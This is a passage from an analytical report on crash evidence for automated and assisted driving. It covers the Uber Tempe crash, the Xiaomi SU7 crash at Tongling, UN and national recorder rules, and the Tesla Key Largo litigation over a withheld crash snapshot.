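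To stop in time, the driver therefore needs to see Herzberg at least 2.9 seconds before the car would reach her. If she is visible for only two seconds, as on the video, the car is 39.3 metres away when the driver first sees her and 9.8 metres away when the driver starts braking. Braking over that distance slows the car only to about 35 mph, so even an attentive driver hits her hard. If she is visible for five seconds, the car starts 98 metres away and stops about 41 metres short of her.

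The operator's looking down could therefore have made little difference or been the reason Herzberg died, depending on how dark the road really was. The in-cabin video can't show which is true, and the forward video would lead a viewer to the wrong answer.

The NTSB made its own estimate, using a police finding that the SUV could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared). The SUV was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, so the NTSB allowed that even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. The SUV reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet (74 metres) away. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped from there by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

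The 1.9-second figure looks like a low estimate. At 0.92 g the car needs about 21 metres to stop, which leaves 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds of travel, before the driver has to brake. The police analysis found that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road.

A person supervising an automated car may react more slowly than someone driving an ordinary one. If the driver in the example first sees Herzberg at the start of the straight but takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car hits her at about 14 mph. With the harder braking that police measured, it barely stops in time. Slower reactions would therefore narrow the margin, but the operator's attention would still matter.

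Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising how badly people perform when they supervise automation and then agreeing with the police that Vasquez caused the crash. There is a tension, because the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" (the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails) but also described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate.

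The two findings can both be true. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, and Uber may also have been unreasonable to expect one person to stay attentive for a whole shift. The first finding depends on distances and reaction times, and the second on what a company should know about the people it employs.

### What Uber could have done differently

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help after the crash.

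Volvo simulated how its own system would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

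Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British research group, got a broadly similar result on a test track, using the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This suggests that the failure was fixable, but not that Uber could have fixed it before the crash.

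The operator camera also produced evidence against the company. Uber said its managers checked the footage at random, but it could not document how often. It told the NTSB that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews of the footage identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

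The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Her supervisor told investigators that he had never watched video of her at work, according to Wired. Another supervisor told the magazine that the company did not want operators to feel spied on. Uber already had cameras that could have revealed the problem, and it knew from the 18 earlier cases that operators used their phones.

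Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the system performed. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second person back in each car. All of this came from interviews, company documents and a leaked email, not from the action log or the video.

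The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against operator complacency. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

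That list omits the system's failure to identify Herzberg, although the report's findings criticise Uber for not managing the risk. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it concentrated on the safeguards that should have caught them. This is a reasonable way to prevent other crashes, but it also puts the operator, the last of those safeguards, first in the statement of cause.

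### The criminal case

Prosecutors first considered whether to charge Uber. The prosecutor for the county that includes Tempe had a potential conflict of interest, so the case went to Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its reasons.

In the same letter, the prosecutor recommended expert analysis of the collision video to establish what the driver "would or should have seen" given the speed, the lighting and other factors, recognising that the footage alone was not enough. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the decision did not exonerate Uber and might have little bearing on future cases.

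Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. The article questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in that situation. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to holding only the person behind the wheel accountable. Their concern is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

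On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment under a plea agreement, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had removed the second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

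By then there was little dispute about the order of events. The system detected Herzberg but could not predict her path, the operator was looking down, and neither responded in time. Once investigators had corrected for the misleading forward video, the records also supported a strong case that an attentive operator could have stopped. But they were not enough to determine how much responsibility belonged to Vasquez for looking away and how much to Uber for depending on her so heavily.

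No court had to divide the fault between the operator and Uber. The operator pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the streaming record against her account of the two phones. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son, so no civil jury decided Uber's share.

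## Whether required recorders capture the handover between machine and person

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier near Tongling, in eastern China, killing the driver and both passengers. The car's driver assistance, Navigate on Autopilot, was on until moments before the impact. The Tongling crash is closer to the usual dispute than the one in Tempe, where investigators had a test car full of recording equipment and an operator who could answer questions. The SU7 was an ordinary production car, its driver could not be questioned, and the first evidence the public saw was the manufacturer's own summary.

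Xiaomi released that summary two days after the crash. The table follows the account in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*.

| Time | Xiaomi's data |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the drive | System gives several minor alerts, including one for hands off the wheel |
| Next eight minutes | Car travels smoothly with the system on |
| Obstacle alert | At 116 km/h, system warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
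| Within about a second | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake to 31% |
| Two to four seconds after the alert | Car hits the barrier at 97 km/h |

The last row is a range because KrASIA puts the impact two seconds after the alert in one passage and three seconds after the driver took over in another. In TechNode's account, the whole sequence took no more than three seconds.

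Those two seconds of uncertainty greatly affect what the driver could have done. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it averaged 29.6 metres per second, so the barrier was between 59 and 118 metres away when the alert sounded. Suppose a driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, one second after the alert.

- If the barrier was two seconds away, the car still hits it at about 92 km/h.
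- If it was three seconds away, the car hits it at about 56 km/h.
- If it was four seconds away, the car stops about 12 metres short.

One second is also a quick reaction. TechNode cites a US government figure of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an urgent alert, and Chinese government guidance that suggested giving drivers at least ten seconds after a warning to take back control.

The data also contains evidence against the driver. According to Xiaomi, she had been slightly distracted and had taken her hands off the wheel at some point. KrASIA reported that hard braking typically needs about 60% on the pedal, and an automotive engineer thought such a sharp turn at that speed could easily have caused a skid.

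Xiaomi gave its driving and system data to the police, according to RTHK's *Xiaomi hands over data in fatal SU7 crash in Anhui* (2025), and Tongling's transport bureau set up a task force. Coverage from those weeks contains no official findings, so the timeline depends on Xiaomi's interpretation of its own data.

### Why control at impact doesn't settle who failed

Xiaomi's statement that the driver took over before the car hit the barrier may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether she still had a realistic chance to avoid the collision or whether the system should have warned her sooner.

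The limits of the SU7's cameras may explain why the warning came so late. According to an engineer's estimate in KrASIA, camera-based systems like the SU7's can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a highway but become much less reliable beyond 60 metres, a distance a car covers in 1.9 seconds at 116 km/h. The car had no lidar, which could have detected the barrier earlier. Its automatic emergency braking did not activate, and TechNode reports that this feature does not respond to barriers and traffic cones. The system may therefore have worked as Xiaomi designed it and still left the driver with very little time.

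Who was in control matters less for legal responsibility under driver assistance than in an automated car, because the driver is responsible throughout. She could be liable whether or not she had touched the wheel. But an investigator who wants to prevent future crashes needs to know how the car and driver came to crash.

A record of who was in control at a single moment can be misleading. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez disengaged Uber's system by turning the wheel just before impact, so a recorder that saved only who was in control at impact would have listed her as the driver.

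This extends beyond two crashes. In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stopped emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds.

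The finding doesn't establish that Autopilot switches itself off so that Tesla can blame the driver, though some of the company's critics took it as evidence of this. A system may disengage late because it detects only at the last moment that it can't handle the situation, and Tesla's crash statistics count any crash in which Autopilot was on in the five seconds before impact. But because Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, a recorder is useful in these cases only if it records the system's state frequently before the impact.

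### What an ordinary crash recorder saves

The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) specifies what they must record. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply in many countries beyond Europe. The regulation covers passenger cars and vans, and the recorder must have no off switch.

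Twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, the recorder saves the car's speed, steering angle and accelerator position, and whether the driver was pressing the brake. It also saves the state of several automated functions, including adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and different categories of automatic steering. For each, the file shows whether it was off, faulty, on but idle, or actively controlling the car. This improves on the recorders in the early Autopilot crashes, which did not save whether automation was engaged.

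The timing is too coarse for a last-second handover, though. At two readings a second, a file could show automatic steering as active in one reading and inactive in the next, with the wheel turned in between. An investigator could not tell whether the driver overrode the system by turning the wheel, or the system disengaged and the driver then took the wheel. The regulation also allows error in the time labels, so a reading labelled one second before impact may come from any point between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself.

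The recorder saves warnings from the emergency braking and lane departure systems, but the list has no entry for a request to hold the wheel or to take over from driver assistance. A file could therefore show that a driver did nothing for four seconds without showing whether the car had issued either request.

The regulation deliberately excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. Its definition of event data also leaves out audio and video. These exclusions protect privacy, but they make the file harder to compare with other evidence. In Tempe, police could compare Hulu's streaming times with the time of the crash. If the file has no clock time, an investigator can make that comparison only by establishing the time of the crash from another source. The recorder counts how many times someone has switched the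 car on, which helps show whether the saved crash happened on the most recent trip.

A recorder also saves nothing unless something triggers it. Under Regulation 160, the main trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and deploying an airbag also counts. Chen and Hynd point out that hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not be severe enough to trigger the recorder. By a rough calculation, a 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h when it strikes a 75 kg pedestrian. Braking at 1 g changes the car's speed by about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so a near miss would not trigger the recorder either. Regulation 160 has a separate trigger for pedestrian protection systems, such as a bonnet that lifts on impact, but not every car has such a system.

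In the United States, where crash recorders remain voluntary, NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 to extend the recorded period from five seconds to 20 and increase the readings from two a second to ten. The more frequent readings would help establish the order of events in a late handover but would not add a record of the driver assistance system's alerts.

The UN group is revising its rules slowly. In June 2026, governments and industry still disagreed about how often recorders should take readings, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of vehicle regulation papers. The catalogue's copy of the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists the next two stages of revision as due in March 2027 and November 2028.

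### Recorders built around the handover

The DSSAD, the recorder for automated driving, deals directly with the handover. In a presentation on the UN group's work, Doherty (2021) says the recorder's purpose is to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver.

UN Regulation 157 was the first to require a recorder that captures the handover. It covers automated lane keeping, which drives the car on motorways while the driver attends to something else. The recorder makes an entry whenever someone activates or deactivates the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or the system begins to stop the car because the driver has not responded. The entry for a deactivation includes its cause, such as a button press or the driver turning the wheel. These entries show whether the driver overrode the system or responded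 to its prompt, which an ordinary crash recorder does not show.

Each entry gives the date and the time to the second. If two events share a timestamp, the record must still show which came first. An investigator can therefore tell that the system requested help before the driver took the wheel, but not necessarily whether the gap was 0.2 or 0.9 seconds.

A broader set of rules, covering automated driving systems in general, was adopted on 24 June 2026, according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026). Gardner expects the recorded data to matter particularly to insurers and enforcement authorities. The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries write into their own law.

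Neither puts recorders into cars immediately. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the new regulation, which takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to do so within about a month. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the global version, but may decide that it can't and give its reasons in writing.

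The new rules keep the list of time-stamped events and add detailed data on the car's movements and sensor information from around the time of a collision or similar trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which the drafters later moved into the regulation's annexes, lists the system's activation and deactivation, the car's exit from the conditions in which the system can drive, and fallback, which is what the car does when it can no longer continue normally. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the data list, wanted it to include takeover requests and anything the system did to prevent a takeover it assessed as unsafe.

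A late correction, in April 2026, made images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The June amendments changed some of the recording specifications again, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, so the adopted rules may differ in detail from the April version.

These requirements are relevant to the suppliers' complaint about excessive data. Fourteen seconds of continuous video at 2 megabits per second would take up only 3.5 megabytes, and a list of control changes needs far less. With recordings this small, the cost depends mostly on how often something triggers a recording and how long the company has to keep it.

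Access to the data is more open than it was in the early Tesla investigations, when outsiders had no commercial tool for reading it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes retrieval through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. People in the car can also see on its display that the system was activated or deactivated, but data protection rules may restrict their access to the times, which are the most important part of the entry for a driver who says the system deactivated just before a crash.

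Regulators are still working out when a handover is complete. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system should reduce its control gradually and be able to take it back if nobody is driving safely. Their papers, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would also require the person to be physically able to use the controls and to have responded appropriately. If there wasn't time for that, the car would have to bring itself to a safer state. Under such a rule, the record would need to show when the handover began, what the person did, and when the system stopped controlling the car, so one timestamp for "deactivated" would no longer be enough.

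According to a Japanese paper for the same meeting, some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive, which makes it harder to find the cause of an accident. Uber's log was useful in Tempe because it recorded how the software classified Herzberg at each moment. A single-model system may have no equivalent classifications to save, so its recorder could document the handover well and still reveal little about why the machine failed.

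### Germany and China

Germany's rules predate the UN's. Since 2017, its road traffic act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and satellite position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. The list of required data is short, but it includes location, which Regulation 160 excludes. With both time and place, an investigator can match a takeover request to a particular bend or set of roadworks. The data is usually kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

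China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026, nine months after the Tongling crash. It would not have covered the SU7 even if it had taken effect earlier, because it applies to automated driving and the car had only driver assistance. The German act and the UN's DSSAD rules also exclude driver assistance.

### Testing the rules on the Xiaomi crash

The table compares what two kinds of recorder would have saved at Tongling. The crash recorder column applies Regulation 160 as written, although China has its own rules for crash recorders. The DSSAD column shows what would have been saved if the SU7 had been an automated car under Regulations 157 and 185.

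| Disputed fact | Crash recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system in control before the driver took over? | Yes, from separate entries for speed control and steering | Yes |
| When did the driver take over? | Roughly | Yes, to about a second or better |
| Did the driver override the system, or did it let go? | Not reliably | Yes |
| How hard did the driver brake? | Pedal on or off, plus how quickly the car slowed | Yes, from the detailed data around the crash |
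| When did the obstacle warning sound? | No | Yes, if it counted as a takeover request |
| Did emergency braking act? | Yes | Yes |
| Had the car warned about hands off the wheel minutes earlier? | No | No |
| When could someone first have seen the barrier? | No | Partly, from the images |
| Was the driver watching the road? | No | Perhaps, depending on what it saves about the driver's status |

The crash recorder would have confirmed much of Xiaomi's summary, including the speed and the turn to the left. It would also have shown that emergency braking did not act, which is evidence about the machine. But it would not have recorded the time of the obstacle warning, which is needed to calculate whether a driver could have stopped.

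A DSSAD would have done much better. Seven seconds before impact, the car was more than 200 metres from the barrier, so the images would have covered most of the approach, perhaps including any signs or cones that marked the roadworks. Investigators would need to treat the images with the same caution as the dark footage from Tempe, but they could compare them with the sensor data and use them to help examine why the system warned the driver only at the end.

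Neither recorder would have covered the earlier part of the drive well, and the hands-off warning came more than eight minutes before the crash. Ignoring several warnings would count against the driver, but if the car gave them so often that she had learned to dismiss them, that would count against the design. Investigators can't tell which happened from a recording of only the last few seconds.

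A more basic problem is that fire can destroy the data. The SU7 burned down to its frame. Regulation 160 requires the data to survive standard crash tests and a loss of power, but those tests don't reproduce a battery fire. The UN group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage by February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), and a proposal in November put it on the agenda of a successor group. Xiaomi was able to publish its data within two days, presumably because the car had sent it to the company's servers before burning. After a fire like this, a copy stored outside the car may be the only one left.

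### The gap for driver assistance

The best recording rules apply only to automated driving systems. The crashes in Tongling, Williston, San Antonio and Philadelphia all involved driver assistance, which is subject to much weaker rules. The reason is partly legal, since a regulator may see less need for a record of who had control if the driver is responsible throughout. But that responsibility also makes it easy to overlook a warning that came too late.

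A car that changes lanes and follows a route by itself still counts as driver assistance if a person must supervise it. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) identifies the boundary between driver assistance and automated driving as an issue that needs a pragmatic approach. Which side a car falls on can determine whether an investigator has a detailed record of the handover or a few readings from a crash recorder.

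UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate approval rules for driver assistance. The crash recorder's list of steering functions is older than those rules and divides driver assistance into parts. A paper for a May 2026 meeting, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, suggested adding one entry for the status of the whole system. That entry would make it easier to see when the system was on, but it would capture the alerts only if the status included them.

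US regulators still rely largely on voluntary measures, even for automated driving. SAE International's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) offers manufacturers a common format and a minimum set of data, because an automated car may hold the only record of its own crash. In October 2026, NHTSA told the UN group that it was updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may cover data recording. The public can comment until July 2027. For driver assistance, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes but does not require them to record any particular data in the car.

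The minimum list that the NTSB requested in April 2026 would fill most of this gap with very little data. At Tongling, its record of alerts would have shown the time of the obstacle warning, if the clock was precise enough. If the recorder had also logged when the sensors first detected the barrier, investigators could have worked out how long the system took to warn the driver. Without such a rule, an investigator has to ask the manufacturer for both times.

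## Whether the holder keeps the record and hands it over

Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows in unusual public detail what can happen when someone asks a manufacturer for its records. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash. Tesla later told the court it did not have this record. The plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer more than five years after the crash.

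### How the snapshot went missing

Tesla calls this kind of record a snapshot. After a crash, the car's computer packs its data into one file, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's systems then unpack the file, spread the contents across several servers and index them under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented" video that shows what the car detected and what it planned to do.

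*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the search failed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but neither identifier led it to a snapshot, so it concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented video that existed. Two months later, the company said it had no more log data.

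The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, Thadani and Siddiqui report that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He strongly opposed Tesla's proposal to switch on the Autopilot computer and see what it held, because starting it could launch software updates and put the data at risk. He worked from an exact copy of the computer's contents instead. Within minutes he found key crash data, marked for deletion but still readable, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

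As was standard practice, the car had automatically marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's servers acknowledged receipt. This design leaves the company as the only party with an easily readable copy. The plaintiffs used the acknowledgement stored on the car to prove that Tesla had received the file. They would have struggled to do so if a fire had destroyed the computer, like the one that burned the Xiaomi at Tongling. Greentheonly told the reporters that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

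### What the recovered data showed

The plaintiffs' augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said Tesla had failed to produce log data showing that the car's radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, and the cause was not recorded.

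Both sides said the snapshot helped them. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

The distances are consistent with both arguments. A driver travelling at 62 mph needs about 316 feet to stop, assuming the same reaction time (1.5 seconds) and braking (7 metres per second squared) used for the Tempe crash.

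- **An attentive driver** could have stopped easily, because McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet.
- **A driver warned at 350 feet** would have had just enough room to stop, although someone reaching for a phone might well take longer than 1.5 seconds.
- **A driver warned at 170 feet** would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph.
- **A car that braked by itself at 170 feet** would have hit it at about 15 mph.

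The radar data therefore mattered a great deal to the claim that a warning could have prevented the crash. The two sides separately disputed whether the car should have braked by itself. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which prevented the cruise control from braking, and they disagreed about whether this also disabled the emergency brakes. Tesla said those brakes were designed only for hazards in the car's own path, and the Tahoe was parked outside it.

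The record of alerts is also easy to misread. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. According to the court's summary, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake 66 seconds before impact, and McGee then received no other alerts before the crash except the one when Autopilot shut off. Both accounts can be true if the remaining warnings came in the first nine seconds of Tesla's 75, in which case none of them was a response to the junction or the Tahoe.

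### Whether Tesla hid it

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had acted deliberately. They said someone at the company had gone into its servers and tried to delete the snapshot, that Tesla had steered the police away from it, and that it had later tried to overwrite the copy on the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla replied that it had made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one, and that the plaintiffs had lost nothing because they now had the data.

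On 14 April 2025, Judge Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She also found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, since their experts had the data and the trial was still three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' fees and costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video, and noted that Tesla might already have paid most of them.

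Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes testimony given at the trial that summer by David Riso, the police investigator. He said a Tesla lawyer had told him that he didn't need a subpoena and what to write in a letter requesting the data. In June 2019, Riso took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had been transmitting data during Riso's visit.

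The most damaging testimony came from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he said someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

This is hard to reconcile with an innocent failure to find a file, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the judge. Thadani and Siddiqui do not date the testimony, and Judge Bloom had already reviewed depositions and considered an allegation of deliberate deletion when she ruled in April. Someone can also delete a file on purpose without intending to keep it from a court. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla, concludes that the company was covering up for Autopilot. But Electrek says Tesla first admitted to having the data in May 2025, while the judge's order shows that Tesla had already admitted it by April. Smith told the Post that the company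 had been "clumsy" but done nothing improper.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put the losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Under Florida's comparative fault rule, Tesla owed only its own share, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which the fault percentages did not reduce, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

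It's unclear how much the missing snapshot affected this result. Judge Bloom decided during the trial that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. In its motion, Tesla called this the most egregious problem with the trial and quoted Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

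In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside experts emphasized Tesla's failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, its weak monitoring of drivers and its marketing. Neither suggested that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, and Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

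Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July 2026, several business groups supported it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that such large awards will discourage companies from adding safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

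### A finding of wilful disregard in another case

A Florida state judge reached a harsher conclusion about Tesla in a different lawsuit. In September 2021, a Model 3 sped through an intersection near Coral Gables, hit two trees and caught fire, killing Nicholas Garcia and his passenger, Jazmin Alcala. The families say the suspension failed, causing the underside of the car to hit the road hard enough to start a battery fire. They asked for Tesla's reports on underside impact tests of its cars.

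According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, Tesla's lawyers said they had supplied all the reports in 2023. In March 2025, five days before a scheduled deposition, Tesla handed over 8,100 more pages, and in July it produced another 123,000 pages of reports, photographs, videos and other test documents. One test simulated a car landing on its underside after driving over a rise, much as the families say happened in the crash. Bolado's *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (2025) reported that the documents' format made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

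In October 2025, Judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two court orders. The finding shows that a developer's assurance that it has handed everything over can be false. It doesn't show that Tesla hid the Key Largo snapshot, because it concerns test reports rather than a crash log, and a different judge made it on different evidence.

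The penalties in the two cases were similar. Judge Robinson also ordered Tesla to pay fees and costs, but he warned that further violations could bring a more severe penalty, such as telling the jury to assume the worst. The family of a 19-year-old woman later asked for case-ending sanctions against Tesla over its underbody test records, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

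### When silence gives a bad record away

A few court cases can't show how often developers withhold records, because successful concealment never becomes public. Economists have studied when withholding evidence is advantageous. Suppose a developer can either show a court a crash log or stay silent, but can't fake the log. Each log has a score between 0 and 1 for how favourable it is to the developer.

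If everyone knows that the log exists, a developer can't protect itself by withholding it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why. Suppose logs' scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst for the developer) to 1 (best), and the court at first assumes that a withheld log scores 0.5. Every developer whose log scores above 0.5 will then show it. The logs still hidden average only 0.25, so once the court realises this, a developer with a score of 0.3 or 0.4 also does better by showing its log. This repeats until only developers with the worst logs have nothing to gain from showing them.

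In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered what happens if the holder might have no record at all. A company whose recorder failed has nothing to hand over, and the court can't distinguish it from one that is withholding its logs. A company can therefore hide logs that would hurt its case.

To see how many, let q be the chance that the developer has a log, and let every score between 0 and 1 be equally likely. The developer withholds any log that scores below some threshold, t. The silent developers are then a mixture of two groups:

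- A fraction 1 − q have no log. Their average score, if anyone could see what happened, would be 0.5.
- A fraction q × t have a log and are hiding it. Their scores average t/2.

The court can't tell these groups apart, so it gives every silent developer the average of the mixture. A developer whose log scores exactly t does equally well by showing it or hiding it, so that average must equal t:

t = ((1 − q)/2 + q t²/2) / ((1 − q) + q t)

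This simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), which gives the results below.

| Chance that the developer has a log | Developer hides logs that score below | Share of silent developers who are hiding a log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

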